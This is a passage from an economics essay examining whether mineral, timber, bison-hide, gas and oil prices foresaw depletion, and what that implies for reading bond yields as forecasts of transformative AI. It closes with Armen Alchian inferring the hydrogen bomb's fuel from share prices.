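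Other researchers have tried to measure the rent, which is difficult because most mining companies process their own ore, so no one pays a market price for it in the ground. In 1991, Robert Halvorsen and Tim Smith estimated how much an additional unit of ore would be worth to such a company, given what it spent on its other inputs. Using data for the Canadian metal mining industry as a whole, they strongly rejected Hotelling's rule. Scott Farrow had also rejected it in 1985, using monthly records from a single underground mine. Under the rule, the rent should have grown at an interest rate, but Farrow's estimate of that interest rate was negative in every version of the model.

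These tests depend on the researcher's model of costs, so a rejection may mean that the model is wrong. In the Canadian nickel industry, the rent was also hard to distinguish from monopoly profit. Kenneth Stollery estimated a rent that grew fairly steadily from 1947 to 1974, as the theory predicts. Robert Cairns then noticed that it had stayed a roughly constant share of the price, as one would expect if the dominant company, INCO, added a fixed percentage markup. Gregory Ellis and Halvorsen later separated the rent from monopoly profit and found that most of the gap between price and cost came from market power.

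Cairns himself estimated the scarcity rent at no more than 5% of the metal's value. A rent that small is reasonable because known reserves in Canada were about 70 times annual production. In Smith's example from the previous section, a resource that will last 70 years earns a rent of only ten cents on a 20-dollar extraction cost.

The Hotelling valuation principle offers a way around the measurement problem. Suppose oil sells for 50 dollars a barrel and costs 20 to extract, so a barrel sold today earns a rent of 30 dollars. If the rent grows at the rate of interest, a barrel sold in ten years will earn more, but discounted to today it is still worth 30 dollars. A field with 100 million barrels should therefore sell for 3 billion dollars, whatever the owner's production schedule.

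Merton Miller and Charles Upton tested the principle in 1985. They took the share prices of American oil and gas producers, adjusted for the companies' other assets and debts, and compared the resulting value of each barrel in the ground with its net price, the current price minus extraction cost. Each extra dollar of net price was associated with about 90 cents of extra value per barrel, which was statistically indistinguishable from the predicted dollar. Economists often cite this as the rule's most successful test.

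When Miller and Upton updated their data, also in 1985, the figure dropped to about 50 cents. Morris Adelman found about the same in actual sales of oil reserves, and Cairns and Graham Davis found 70 cents for gold. Davis and Cairns attributed the shortfall for oil partly to falling pressure, which limits how fast a field can produce, so owners cannot choose freely when to sell. They also argued that oil prices do not rise fast enough for the net price to grow at the rate of interest.

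A simple calculation shows how these two facts could produce Adelman's result. If a field produces evenly for 15 years, and its owners expect the net price to stay flat and discount at 10%, a barrel in the ground is worth 51% of today's net price. Buyers who paid half were behaving as though they did not expect scarcity to raise prices quickly. Their offers may be better evidence of beliefs than the price of oil is, though they also reflect taxes, risk and buyers' other concerns.

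The most favourable result for Hotelling comes from old-growth timber. Old-growth forests in the American Pacific Northwest take centuries to replace, so they are effectively non-renewable. Logging companies bid at public auctions for the right to cut them, and the winning bid is a good measure of the rent. Livernois, Henry Thille and Xianqiang Zhang found in 2006 that these bids grew in a way that implied a believable interest rate of 8.6%. Bids varied too much for the test to be decisive, but it makes sense that timber would fit the theory better than minerals. The rent can be observed at auction, and loggers know how many trees are standing, whereas a mining company may revise its estimate of an ore body every few years, and each revision moves the rent away from its earlier path.

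### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The best-known test of mineral prices was a bet between the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to make resources scarce, and the economist Julian Simon, who expected human ingenuity to make them cheaper. Simon let Ehrlich choose the raw materials and the period, and Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten over the ten years from 29 September 1980. Simon would pay Ehrlich any increase in their real price, and Ehrlich would pay Simon any decrease. By 1990 the real prices of all five had fallen, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque.

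Simon offered a second, larger bet and again let Ehrlich choose the materials and dates. Ehrlich refused, but in 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a bet on different indicators, which Simon turned down.

Simon won his bet partly through luck. It began when prices were unusually high, and tin accounted for most of the loss among the three of the five metals that Krautkraemer's figures cover. Equal sums invested in copper, nickel and tin in 1980 would have lost 30% of their real value by 1990, but without tin the loss would have been 8%.

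The same figures can be used to rerun the bet from other starting dates. Ehrlich would have won easily between 1960 and 1970, when the three metals gained 51%. Simon would have won the decades beginning in 1965, 1970, 1975 and 1985, though the 1970 decade by only 2%. Simon's record is good, but the decades overlap and a few large price swings dominate the results.

Kirchner replayed Simon and Ehrlich's bet over longer periods and found that its outcome depends on the dates and the materials. Simon would still have been ahead in 2000. By 2010, chromium, copper and nickel were all more expensive than in 1980. If the two had made their bet in 1900, Simon would have led for the first 99 years, but by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper than in 1900.

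The bet was also a poor test of whether prices predict scarcity, because both men were predicting how prices would change. If metal traders in 1980 had shared Ehrlich's fears, they would already have bid up prices, and Ehrlich would have gained nothing from being right. To win, he needed scarcity to grow faster than traders expected. Simon's victory suggests that traders in 1980 had, if anything, overestimated future scarcity.

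### What the record supports

Mineral and fuel prices did not forecast exhaustion, and these resources did not run out. Of the ten minerals and fuels listed in Stanford's *Depletable Resources*, nine had larger proven reserves in 1990 than in 1950, despite forty years of extraction. Copper reserves grew from 100 million to 350 million tonnes, and oil reserves from 104 billion to just over a trillion barrels. Krautkraemer adds that the world used about 250 billion barrels of oil between 1991 and 2000, yet reserves were slightly larger at the end of the decade than at the start.

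An owner who left copper in the ground in 1950 to profit from a shortage would have waited in vain. People who took low prices as a sign that no shortage was coming were mostly right about the following decades. The price rises of the 1970s were a less reliable guide. Slade read them as a sign of scarcity, but most of them reversed.

None of this refutes Hotelling's rule. Livernois simulated a hundred years of prices that obeyed it, with improving technology, four unexpected discoveries and random noise. An economist with only the first fifty or sixty years of data would have found almost no trace of the rule. Livernois concludes that scarcity rent may have been the least important influence on mineral prices so far.

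Tin was the only mineral in Stanford's list whose reserves shrank, falling from 6 million to 4.2 million tonnes. Its real price in 1990 was 43% below its 1960 level. Reserves are only what companies have found and can profitably extract, so the decline does not mean the world was about to run out of tin. But a person watching only the price would not have known that reserves had fallen.

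## Why depletion could approach without a rise in price

Tin became cheaper while its known reserves shrank. This can happen for several reasons, often in combination. The scarcity rent may be too small to notice, the stock may have no owner, owners may plan only a few decades ahead, or new technology may prove everyone's forecasts wrong. Each of these violates at least one of the four conditions for inferring expectations about the future from a price.

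### A rent too small to notice

Depletion raises a metal's price through the rent, so the rise is small when rent is a small part of the price. Suppose rent makes up 5% of the price, the most that Cairns estimated for Canadian mines, and grows at an interest rate of 5%. It then adds 0.25% a year to the price, and a fall in extraction costs of about 0.26% a year is enough to cancel that. Economists suspect that long-run inflation indices are off by about one percentage point a year, which is four times the rent's contribution.

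Hart and Spiro (2011) argue in *The elephant in Hotelling's room* that oil and coal are in this position. Earlier empirical studies, their own calculations of past and future rent shares, and possible theoretical explanations all led them to conclude that rents had historically been marginal or non-existent and almost certainly did not dominate fossil fuel prices in 2011. This is easiest to believe for coal, since known reserves would last more than a century at current rates of use, and in Smith's example a resource that far from exhaustion earns almost no rent.

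Giberson's *Hotelling Takedown* concludes from these results that Hotelling's rule has little significance for the real world. That is fair if the aim is to explain last year's oil price. The Minneapolis Fed also reports that standard models based on the rule cannot explain how much commodity prices vary. But even a tiny rent can grow at the rate of interest, so a small rent does not show that owners are ignoring the future.

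Hart (2016), in *Non-renewable resources in the long run*, built a model in which the price does not signal depletion for decades, even though owners foresee everything. Workers in the model either mine or make other goods. Better mining methods do not necessarily make the metal cheaper, because wages rise as the rest of the economy becomes more productive. If both sectors improve at the same pace, the price stays flat while consumption of the metal grows with the economy.

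The price eventually rises because miners have to dig deeper. Each tonne they remove pushes later miners a little deeper, and the rent measures the extra cost to those later miners. While a deposit widens with depth, the next layer holds plenty of ore that is only slightly harder to reach, so this extra cost is tiny. Once the deposit starts to narrow, each extra tonne pushes later miners farther down.

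Hart assumed that the world's copper deposits widen with depth and then narrow. In the resulting forecast, the copper price falls slowly until about 2050, and rent is a very small part of it. The price then rises, and rent moves towards 40% of it. For oil, rent is low until around 2030 and then makes up about 20% of the price, and the oil is exhausted around 2125. These dates depend on the assumed shape of deposits that nobody has fully surveyed. Even so, the copper forecast shows that perfect foresight is compatible with decades of falling prices.

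The condition of separable influences fails here, because an observer would have to know extraction costs to within a few per cent to detect the rent, and mining companies rarely publish figures that precise.

### A stock that nobody owns

In Hotelling's model, the owner of an oil deposit can leave a barrel in the ground because it will still be there next year, but a hunter on the open plains who spares an animal leaves it for the next hunter. Since no hunter can gain by waiting, none holds back supply, and the price does not rise in anticipation of a shortage.

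Taylor (2011), in *Buffalo Hunt*, studied this problem in the near-extinction of the North American bison. The herds numbered perhaps 25 to 30 million in the sixteenth century, and settlement and hunting had reduced them to between 10 and 15 million by 1865. Then, in 1870 or 1871, tanners in England and Germany discovered how to turn bison hides into tough leather for boot soles and machine belts. Hunters flocked to the Great Plains, and Taylor estimates that they killed almost nine million animals between 1871 and 1883 to export about six million hides. By the late 1880s fewer than 100 wild bison remained in the Great Plains states.

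A crew of four hunters could kill and skin about 60 animals a day, which at three dollars a hide brought in 4,500 dollars a month. The same four people might have earned 200 dollars a month between them as ranch hands or labourers. As the herds thinned, a day's hunting yielded fewer hides and the less skilled hunters left, but the best could still make a living from the animals that remained.

An owner of the herd would have behaved differently. Taylor calculates that a herd of 7.5 million, half of what the plains could support, would have grown by about 750,000 a year. The owner could have sold that many hides every year without shrinking the herd, earning a 10% return even if the price never rose. Oil in the ground cannot offer this because it does not grow.

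The price of hides hardly reflected any of this.

| Year | Price of a hide | State of the herds |
|---|---|---|
| 1871 | $3.93 | Hide hunting begins |
| 1875 | $3.84 | Exports peak at about a million bison hides |
| 1879 | $3.12 | Hunters finish off the southern herd |
| 1882 | $3.37 | Hunting of the northern herd is near its peak |
| 1885 | $3.28 | Commercial hunting is over |

These estimates are for hides in general. Records of bison hide prices are too patchy to use, so Taylor filled the gaps in American trade figures with an index of leather prices. Most American prices fell faster than hide prices between 1871 and 1885, so hides became somewhat more expensive relative to other goods. But bison had little to do with that, because even in 1875 their hides made up only 3% to 4% of world hide exports. Boot makers could use cattle hides instead. Taylor found comparable prices for 36 months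 between 1878 and 1880, and in those months the prices of bison and cattle sole leather moved closely together, with an average correlation of 0.87.

Prices did rise for bison products that cattle could not replace. Robes, made from the thick winter coat, became more expensive as the herds disappeared, and so did hunting trophies. Robe prices would have given some warning, but hides were the reason for the slaughter.

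In August 1872 *The Times* of London reported that hunters would wipe out the bison herds within a few years if the trade continued, and that hides were selling cheaply in England and might become cheaper still. The naturalist Joel Allen wrote in 1876 that extermination was all but certain. Neither could have made money from the forecast by buying bison hides, since their price depended on the market for cattle hides.

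Two of the four conditions therefore failed. The ability to act was missing, because nobody could profit by holding animals back. Depletion was also unlikely to raise the price, because losing every bison would barely have affected the supply of leather. A flat price was therefore compatible with either a well-managed herd or a slaughter.

Historians have more often blamed the railways or the US Army for the slaughter of the bison. Taylor points out that the Union Pacific railway crossed the plains four or five years before the slaughter began. Taylor tested whether the new tanning method was responsible by comparing imports into Britain and France, where tanners could use bison hides, with imports into Canada, where there is no sign that they could. Between 1872 and 1879 the American share of British and French raw hide imports was about five percentage points higher than normal, a roughly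 tenfold increase. Canada had no similar surge. Taylor admits that the case is circumstantial, but trade explains the timing better than the railways do.

The steady price also weakened the incentive to save the animals. Congress passed a bill in 1874 to restrict the killing of female bison, but President Grant did not sign it and it never became law. Taylor suggests that governments or private owners might have moved sooner if prices had soared. A few ranchers captured and bred bison, and almost all the bison alive today descend from five such herds.

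Oil has had ownership problems too. Van Veldhuizen and Sonnemans (2011), in *Nonrenewable Resources, Strategic Behavior and the Hotelling Rule*, note that in the early American industry the law gave people rights to parcels of land rather than to whole oil fields. Neighbours drilled into the same field, and oil that one left in the ground could flow to another, so each had a reason to pump quickly. American companies in the Middle East had a similar reason in the 1960s and 1970s, because they correctly expected governments to confiscate their fields. But insecure ownership cannot explain the whole record, because owners of many other minerals have had secure rights for long periods, and the prices of those minerals have rarely risen steadily either.

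### Owners who plan a few decades ahead

Even a secure owner may not think about a shortage 60 years away. Spiro (2014), in *Resource Prices and Planning Horizons*, models owners who plan a fixed number of years ahead, carry out the plan's first year, and then make a new plan of the same length. Economists call this a rolling horizon.

Suppose a country's mines hold 100 million tonnes of a metal, and selling more than 2 million tonnes a year would push the price below the cost of extracting the last tonne sold. Owners who plan 20 years ahead can therefore sell at most 40 million tonnes within their plan. Since the other 60 million would be left over anyway, holding anything back seems pointless. The owners sell 2 million tonnes this year, at a price that just covers the cost of extracting the last one. A year later, they make another 20-year plan with 98 million tonnes in the ground and reach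 the same conclusion.

This continues for 30 years, until only 40 million tonnes remain. The owners' plan now covers the whole stock, so they start to ration it and the price climbs. It climbs faster than it would have if they had planned further ahead from the start, because they have already sold so much. If extraction had become cheaper during the first 30 years, the price would have fallen until the rationing began. The interest rate has no effect on the price during those years, which would help explain why economists have struggled to find the link between the two that Hotelling predicted.

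The owners also have little chance to learn from their mistake, because each year they expect a flat price and the price stays flat. An owner who assumed that all the others were far-sighted would predict rising prices and be wrong for three decades.

Spiro accepts that if owners could correctly calculate a mine's resale value, the length of their plans would not matter and the price would follow Hotelling's path. An owner who plans to leave the business in 20 years can sell to someone who will still be in it, and the buyer should pay for future scarcity. But if owners only assign a fixed, guessed value to whatever remains, the price still stays flat for a long time.

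A far-sighted investor could also buy up reserves and wait. In Spiro's simulations, a small owner who does this usually gains only 0.5% to 5%, because the extra profits arrive so late that discounting removes most of their value. A very large investor could buy enough reserves to move the market back to Hotelling's path, but would have to wait decades for the profits.

Some evidence suggests that real owners plan this way. Oil company representatives told Spiro that they did not start projects unless they expected a profit within 15 to 20 years. Officials who managed government-owned resources in Scandinavia said that the distant future was too uncertain to include in a business plan, and that they extracted as long as the price covered their costs. This evidence comes from a few conversations, and people may describe their decisions as simpler than they are.

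Van Veldhuizen and Sonnemans tested the idea in a laboratory by pairing participants as rival producers, giving some pairs large stocks and others small ones, and comparing their output with what fully rational rivals would have produced. Producers with small stocks took account of the future and their prices were roughly right, while those with large stocks considered it significantly less and their prices stayed too low throughout. The experiment covers a few rounds rather than decades of mining, but it separates the effect of stock size from the other differences between rich and poor mines.

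#### The fit to oil prices

Spiro then applied the model to oil from 1949 to 2009, using data on the American economy scaled up to represent the world. The horizon that fitted best was 38 years, and Spiro's main simulation uses 40. In that simulation, oil becomes gradually cheaper after the Second World War because extraction improves and nobody anticipates a shortage. In 1998 the remaining oil becomes small enough to be used up within the owners' horizon, and the price rises sharply, as the real price did. If the owners are far-sighted instead, the price starts to rise in about 1960, roughly 40 years too early. Neither version reproduces the price shocks of the 1970s, which Spiro attributes to wars, market power and economic policy.

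The match is less impressive than it looks because Spiro chose the horizon partly to fit the price. In an earlier version of the paper, *Resource extraction, capital accumulation and time horizon* (Spiro, 2011), a test across many commodities suggested a horizon of 20 to 25 years. In the 2014 model, any horizon below 30 years keeps scarcity from affecting the price until after 2009. Such a horizon would explain the long fall in the oil price, but not the rise after 1998.

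The model also implies that rent made up 80% to 90% of the oil price in the late 2000s, whereas Hart and Spiro had concluded that rent almost certainly did not dominate it. The difference arises largely because the model uses an average extraction cost, 12 dollars a barrel in 2008, and has no cartel, so it treats almost everything above that cost as scarcity rent. In the estimates Spiro used, costs ranged from about 4 to 6 dollars in Saudi Arabia to between 15 and 30 in Nigeria. The price had to cover the most expensive barrels buyers needed, and OPEC, the exporters' cartel, was limiting supply, so part of the gap between price and average cost would have existed even if oil had been in no danger of running out.

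Later prices also count against the 80% to 90% figure. Taken at face value, the model predicted that oil would keep getting more expensive, but the price of a barrel fell from more than 100 dollars in May 2014, the date of Spiro's paper, to less than 30 by early 2016. Spiro had acknowledged that new technology or exploration might make scarcity recede again, though the model includes neither. The model explains the decades when the price did not signal depletion better than it explains the rise that followed.

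If Spiro is right about those decades, the market did not meet the condition that traders be informed. Owners had figures for their reserves but did not use them to consider what would happen after their plans ended.

### Technology that traders did not expect

American natural gas is an example of the opposite mistake. In the early 2000s the country's gas fields seemed to be declining, and companies built terminals to import liquefied gas by ship. The benchmark price averaged almost nine dollars per million British thermal units in 2008, about four times its level in the late 1990s. In early July of that year, buyers were paying more than eight dollars for gas to be delivered in 2012.

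Meanwhile, drillers were learning to release gas from shale, a dense rock, by drilling sideways through it and fracturing it with high-pressure fluid. American gas production rose by a third between 2005 and 2012, and the price averaged about 2.75 dollars in 2012. The Sabine Pass terminal in Louisiana, which opened in 2008 to receive imports, began exporting gas in 2016.

The contracts for 2012 were futures, which fix a price today for delivery on a later date. Traders who expect a shortage can buy them and profit if they are right, so futures prices should reflect expectations more directly than the spot price, the price for immediate delivery. Central banks and the International Monetary Fund have used oil futures prices as forecasts for this reason.

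Alquist and Kilian (2010), in *What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?*, tested how well oil futures prices predict the price of oil. They compared these prices with the no-change forecast, which assumes that oil will cost the same in the future as it does today. If oil costs 60 dollars and the 12-month futures price is 66, the futures forecast for a year ahead is 66 and the no-change forecast is 60. They used prices from January 1991 to February 2007 and looked one, three, six, nine and 12 months ahead.

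The no-change forecast was more accurate than the futures forecast at every horizon except three months, judged by average squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. The differences were not statistically significant. At one month, the futures forecast's average squared error was 2% larger, and it predicted the direction of the price change correctly only 44% of the time. Professional forecasters surveyed over the same period did much worse than the no-change forecast.

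So a futures price of 66 dollars, when oil costs 60, is poor evidence that oil is about to become scarcer. Oil traders were not necessarily ignorant, since in an efficient market only news moves the price much, and nobody can forecast news.

Alquist and Kilian trace much of the futures market's inaccuracy to the benefit of having oil in storage, which economists call the convenience yield. A refinery that runs out of oil has to shut down, so refiners who fear an interruption pay more for oil they can have immediately. This can push the spot price above the futures price even if nobody expects oil to be scarce in the long run. The gap between the two prices moved as this explanation predicts around the Gulf War of 1990–91 and the Iraq War of 2003. A high spot price may therefore reflect worry about supply over the next few months rather than about how much oil is left in the ground.

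Depletion takes decades, but futures trading is mostly short-term. Although the New York exchange introduced seven-year oil contracts in 1999, Alquist and Kilian found little trading beyond one year. Industry sources told them that one trader signing a couple of medium-term contracts could move the price by several dollars in a day. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, nevertheless cited the six-year price in 2004 as a guide to the long-term cost of supply.

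Traders in these markets were not always informed or able to trade on their views. Gas traders did not know how much shale would yield, and few could have known, because drillers were still finding out. Traders with a view on oil more than a year or so ahead would have struggled to trade on it without moving the price against themselves.

The gas and bison prices were misleading in opposite directions. In 1875 buyers could not tell from the price of hides that hunters would destroy the southern herd within four years. Hides stayed expensive enough to keep hunters on the plains, but never became so expensive that many people thought bison worth breeding. The high price of gas in 2008 reflected a real shortage, but one that was about to end, partly because the price made drilling in shale profitable.

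## Whether traders know what is coming, and whether they can act on it

Gas traders in 2008 did not know how much gas shale would yield, and hunters in the 1870s could not profit from knowing that the bison were disappearing. Both problems are easy to see in hindsight. An economist studying today's copper price has a harder task, because judging whether mine owners know how much copper is left seems to require already knowing the amount.

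Richard Norgaard, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought this difficulty ruined prices as a measure of long-run scarcity. His argument in *Economic Indicators of Resource Scarcity* (1990) has four premises:

- If the owners of a resource know how scarce it is, their decisions and the resulting prices will reflect the scarcity.
- If they know, an economist could simply ask them.
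- If they do not know, prices are as likely to reflect their ignorance as the facts.
- Nobody can tell whether they know without already knowing whether the resource is scarce.

So a price either repeats what an economist could learn by asking or means nothing, and nobody can tell which.

Under Hotelling's theory, an owner who knows the size of a resource stock can work out how fast to sell it. Norgaard (1986) pointed out in *The Scarcity of Resource Economics* that economists were using the theory in reverse, to infer the size of the stock from owners' behaviour. Suppose the copper owners in two countries all believe that they have enough for a century. In one country they are right, but in the other the mines will be empty in 20 years. Owners in both countries will sell at the same rate and price until somebody discovers the mistake.

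The same objection applies to extraction costs. Barnett and Morse attributed falling costs to technology improving faster than deposits were getting worse. That explanation assumes producers use the cheapest deposits first. But Norgaard cites a 1944 study in which Harold Barger and Sam Schurr found that American oil producers kept moving to new fields with more productive wells than the old ones. Costs could have fallen simply because companies had not known at first where the best oil was.

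### How well the premises hold up

Prices may not reflect scarcity even when resource owners know about it. Norgaard says that owners must also act on what they know in the best possible way, and the bison hunters had no reason to do so. Future buyers are also missing from the market, since people born in 2150 cannot bid for copper today. Norgaard argues that if only living people hold rights to a resource, it can be efficient in market terms for them to use it all.

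An economist who asks people in the industry about future scarcity may not get a reliable answer. A mining company knows its own ore body, and a geologist may know a region, but perhaps nobody knows the total. An owner who expects a shortage may also keep quiet while buying more land. People who do answer are often wrong. Neumayer (2000), in *Scarce or Abundant?*, notes that many forecasters in the early 1970s expected the world to use six times as much nuclear power in the mid-1990s as it did, and that prominent forecasts from the early 1980s put the price of oil almost five times too high. Krautkraemer adds that oil forecasts have persistently predicted prices that were too high and output that was too low.

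Norgaard also treats owners as either informed or ignorant, when most are somewhere in between. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance of a severe copper shortage within 20 years. If owners are informed, the price will jump now if the shortage is coming and stay put if it is not. If they are ignorant, it will stay put either way. The price has not jumped. The observer's new estimate depends on q, the probability that owners are informed:

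probability of shortage = 0.2 × (1 − q) / (0.2 × (1 − q) + 0.8)

If q is zero, the estimate stays at 20%. It falls to about 11% if q is 50%, and to about 2% if q is 90%. A quiet price is therefore some evidence against a shortage, as long as owners had some chance of foreseeing it.

This makes it important to estimate q without knowing how much copper is left. Norgaard overstates his case when he says this is impossible, because an economist can learn what traders know and how far ahead they look without knowing what is underground. Loggers can count trees before an auction, and oil companies told Spiro that they planned 15 to 20 years ahead. Neumayer cites two writers on resource markets who suspected that traders looked only five to ten years ahead, or ten to 20.

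Most such facts, however, suggest that owners know little about the distant future. For a shortage a century away, q is probably low, so Norgaard's practical conclusion still holds even though the argument for it is too strong. The market price of the passenger pigeon, once a common game bird in North America, hardly changed as the bird went extinct. Neumayer cites this as a case in which the market apparently failed to anticipate the extinction.

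Farrow and Krautkraemer (1991) criticised Norgaard's essay. According to Neumayer, Norgaard replied that researchers can test whether owners believe a resource is scarce, but not whether it is. This claim is narrower and easier to defend than the claim that prices have no meaning. In a later survey, Krautkraemer still ranked price and rent above extraction cost as scarcity indicators, because they include expectations about the future "at least to the extent possible". David Stern, who reviewed Norgaard's critique in *The Theory of Natural Resource Scarcity Indicators*, recommended building models and scenarios of supply and demand instead of looking for a perfect indicator.

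The same limit applies to bond yields. They may show whether investors expect transformative AI soon, but not whether those investors are in a position to know.

### Prices as pooled knowledge

The strongest answer to Norgaard is that a price can reflect knowledge that no single person has. Suppose 100 mine owners each estimate how much copper remains, and each is typically off by 40%. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is typically off by only 4%. A market price gives more weight to rich and confident traders than a simple average would, but it combines scattered estimates in a similar way, so it would be a far better guide than one owner's estimate.

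Traders can also profit by finding things out and acting quickly. *Resources* magazine described what happened to oil after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Buyers who feared future price increases tried to add to their stocks, which raised prices at once. American stocks of petroleum products were higher in September 1990 than a year earlier. A shortage that has already arrived usually reduces stocks, so when stocks and prices are both high, buyers are probably preparing for something they expect.

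Pooling estimates cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If all 100 owners overlook a new method that will double the usable stock, averaging their estimates does not correct the mistake. Much the same happened with shale gas, where the knowledge that mattered most did not yet exist.

Prices also can't reflect everything investors could find out, because investors need to profit from finding it out. Suppose a million-dollar survey would show whether an oil company's land holds twice as much oil as investors think. If the share price rose to its correct level as soon as a buyer with the survey placed an order, the buyer would have spent the million dollars for nothing. Nobody would then commission surveys, and the price could not reflect what surveys would have found. But if nobody else has a survey, the first person to commission one can buy shares cheaply and make a large profit if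 the land does hold more oil.

Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), concluded that prices can reflect only part of what informed traders know. Those traders recover the cost of gathering information by trading on the part that stays hidden. It can stay hidden because some people trade for unrelated reasons, such as investing a pension contribution, and onlookers cannot tell their orders from informed ones.

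In their model, an asset's payoff has one component that traders can learn about at a cost c and another that nobody can learn about. The share of the learnable component's variation that the price leaves hidden is

(e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the learnable component divided by the variance of the other. Suppose the top of the fraction is 0.1. If the two components vary equally, n is 1 and the price hides only 10% of what traders could learn. If n is 0.2, it hides half. If n is 0.1 or less, studying the asset isn't worth the cost, so nobody does it and the price reveals nothing.

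This matters for distant changes because n probably shrinks as the horizon lengthens. An analyst can learn a lot about next year's copper output by counting mines and trucks. The price of copper in 2060 depends more on inventions and governments that nobody can study yet, so few people will pay to learn the part that can be learned.

### Right ten years too early

Even a trader with valuable information may be unable to act on it. Neumayer explains that prices would accurately reflect future scarcity if people could trade every good for delivery at every future date. But there is no active market in, for example, copper for delivery in 2080. Feddersen, Habermacher and colleagues write in *Energy modeling post 1973* that the economist William Nordhaus showed in 1973 that without a full set of such markets, nothing restrains short-sighted traders.

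A far-sighted trader could instead buy something today and hold it, but that takes money and time. Suppose shares in a mining company cost 100 dollars. Most investors expect them to be worth 163 dollars in ten years, a return of 5% a year, the same as they could earn elsewhere. A fund manager has discovered that the shares will be worth 300 dollars then. An investor who was sure of this and could wait ten years should pay up to 184 dollars, the present value of 300 dollars at 5%.

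The manager's clients have agreed to fund her for only two years, so she cares mainly about the price in two years. Suppose there is a 10% chance that other investors will have made her discovery by then. In that case the shares will sell for 203 dollars, and otherwise for 110. The probability-weighted average is about 120 dollars, which is worth 108 today. She therefore stops buying when the price reaches 108, after it has risen by only a tenth of the 84 dollars that her knowledge justifies.

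If the price falls in the meantime, the manager may have to sell at a loss. Suppose she buys at 100 dollars, using 100 million dollars from clients and another 100 million borrowed at 5%. Two years later a recession has cut the share price to 70. The holding is worth 140 million dollars and the debt has grown to 110 million, so the clients have lost 70% of their money. They demand the rest back, and she has to sell, pushing the price down further, even though her evidence is as good as when she bought. If the clients had stayed for ten years, they would have had about 437 million dollars after repaying the debt.

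Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, argue that this is a general problem. Arbitrage here means buying what is too cheap and selling what is too expensive until the difference disappears. They point out that a fairly small number of specialists do this with other people's money, whereas textbooks assume that anyone can do it without capital or risk. Arbitrage can therefore fail when prices are furthest from the underlying values, because the specialists have lost the most by then.

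Some investors, such as rich families and university endowments, can hold an asset for decades because they have no impatient clients. But patience has to be profitable, and in Spiro's simulations a small far-sighted owner of mineral reserves usually gained little from it. The manager's difficulty also depends less on when the change arrives than on when other investors start to expect it. If there were a 50% chance that they would start expecting it within two years, she would pay 142 dollars instead of 108.

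### What traders can know about AI

Copper owners had a reason to think about copper, but a pension fund may buy 30-year government bonds because it owes pensions for 30 years, without any view about AI. Low long-term yields might mean that investors had considered transformative AI and found it unlikely, or that few of the people who move those yields had considered it at all. This is Norgaard's circle again, and as with minerals, resolving it requires evidence about the traders themselves.

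Anyone can use a new AI model or read its test scores on the day of its release. Outsiders have a much harder time finding out how much AI is speeding up AI development, which matters greatly for forecasts of explosive growth. The best evidence on this is inside a few companies.

Suppose an AI company lets an outside evaluator study its internal records. The evaluator reports that AI is greatly speeding up the company's research, but the company withholds most of the supporting evidence because it could help competitors.

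Traders would then have the evaluator's conclusion but could not check most of the reasons for it. Investors who trusted the evaluator could still act on the report, but those who did not could not resolve their doubts by paying for more research, as an oil investor might pay for another survey. In Grossman and Stiglitz's terms, the cost of learning would be very high for anyone outside the company.

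Employees who see such evidence could in principle bring it into prices by trading, but securities law restricts their trading in their employer's shares on confidential information, and their savings are tiny next to the government bond market. Some of what they know will still reach investors through new products and chip orders.

Even with access to the laboratories, investors could see research speeding up and still not know how soon companies will reorganise around AI or whether growth will jump from 2% to 30%. Laboratory staff may know more than bond traders about the technology and less about the economy. Perhaps nobody is well informed about both, which is a reason to look at a price that combines their views, although, as with shale, that price cannot contain information that nobody has.

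Traders with a view on AI are better placed to act on it than those betting that copper will run out. AI companies release important models every few months, so a fund manager who expects rapid progress may not have to wait ten years for others to agree. If the change is close, limits to arbitrage are therefore a weaker explanation for prices that have not moved. They matter more for a bet on AI in the 2040s, and most for a bet on extinction, which might never pay out.

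### Ways out of the circle

Norgaard suggests asking people, which is a reasonable start. *Divergent* (2026), a commentary from the asset manager Robeco, describes a February 2026 poll of economists by the University of Chicago's Clark Center. Nearly 60% said that AI would probably have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate. The neutral rate, also called the natural rate or r*, is the short-term real rate expected once temporary shocks have passed.

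The poll is useful because it asked about the interest rate directly, but economists could give the same answer for different reasons. One may expect AI to change little. Another may expect rapid growth but think its effects on saving and investment will cancel out. A third may expect transformative AI in 2060, too late to affect the rates they had in mind. These economists also do not necessarily trade bonds. Robeco notes that shares in financial services, freight logistics and commercial property brokers fell sharply in the weeks before the poll was published because investors feared AI would disrupt those businesses. Shareholders may have been more worried than the economists, or they may have been thinking about particular companies while the economists thought about the whole economy.

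A better survey would ask people who manage large bond portfolios for the probability that world growth will exceed, say, 10% in any year before 2040, and what they would expect yields to do if they became certain of it. The first answer would measure their belief, and the second would show whether that belief would move prices in a known direction. It would also help to ask whether they had considered the question before, because an investor who makes up a probability during the interview has not been trading on it.

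Survey respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly, so what traders do is a useful check on their answers. If bond yields move unusually on days when AI companies release models, as Andrews and Farboodi found, then at least some bond traders are paying attention. But these movements show only how beliefs changed, and investors can react sensibly to each new model while starting from a badly mistaken view of the next 20 years.

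The remaining approach is to see whether the people with the best information risk their own money on what they expect. A laboratory researcher who says that transformative AI is five years away, but puts a fifth of their salary into an ordinary pension, may not fully believe it. One who borrows heavily at a fixed long-term rate probably does. Shares in the researcher's employer are a poorer guide, because keeping them may reflect confidence in the company more than any view about economic growth, and selling them may only mean that the researcher wants to buy a house.

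## Prices before wars, inventions and inflation

Share prices can sometimes reveal a secret that insiders are keeping. In the early 1950s Armen Alchian was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He wanted to know which metal the government was using as fuel for its new hydrogen bomb. RAND's engineers would not tell him, so he looked for the answer in the stock market.

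### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

Alchian had four candidates for the hydrogen bomb's fuel: lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. He used a government yearbook to find the companies that produced them and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's shares had risen sharply. He circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", and within days RAND told him to withdraw it. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a lithium-fuelled bomb.

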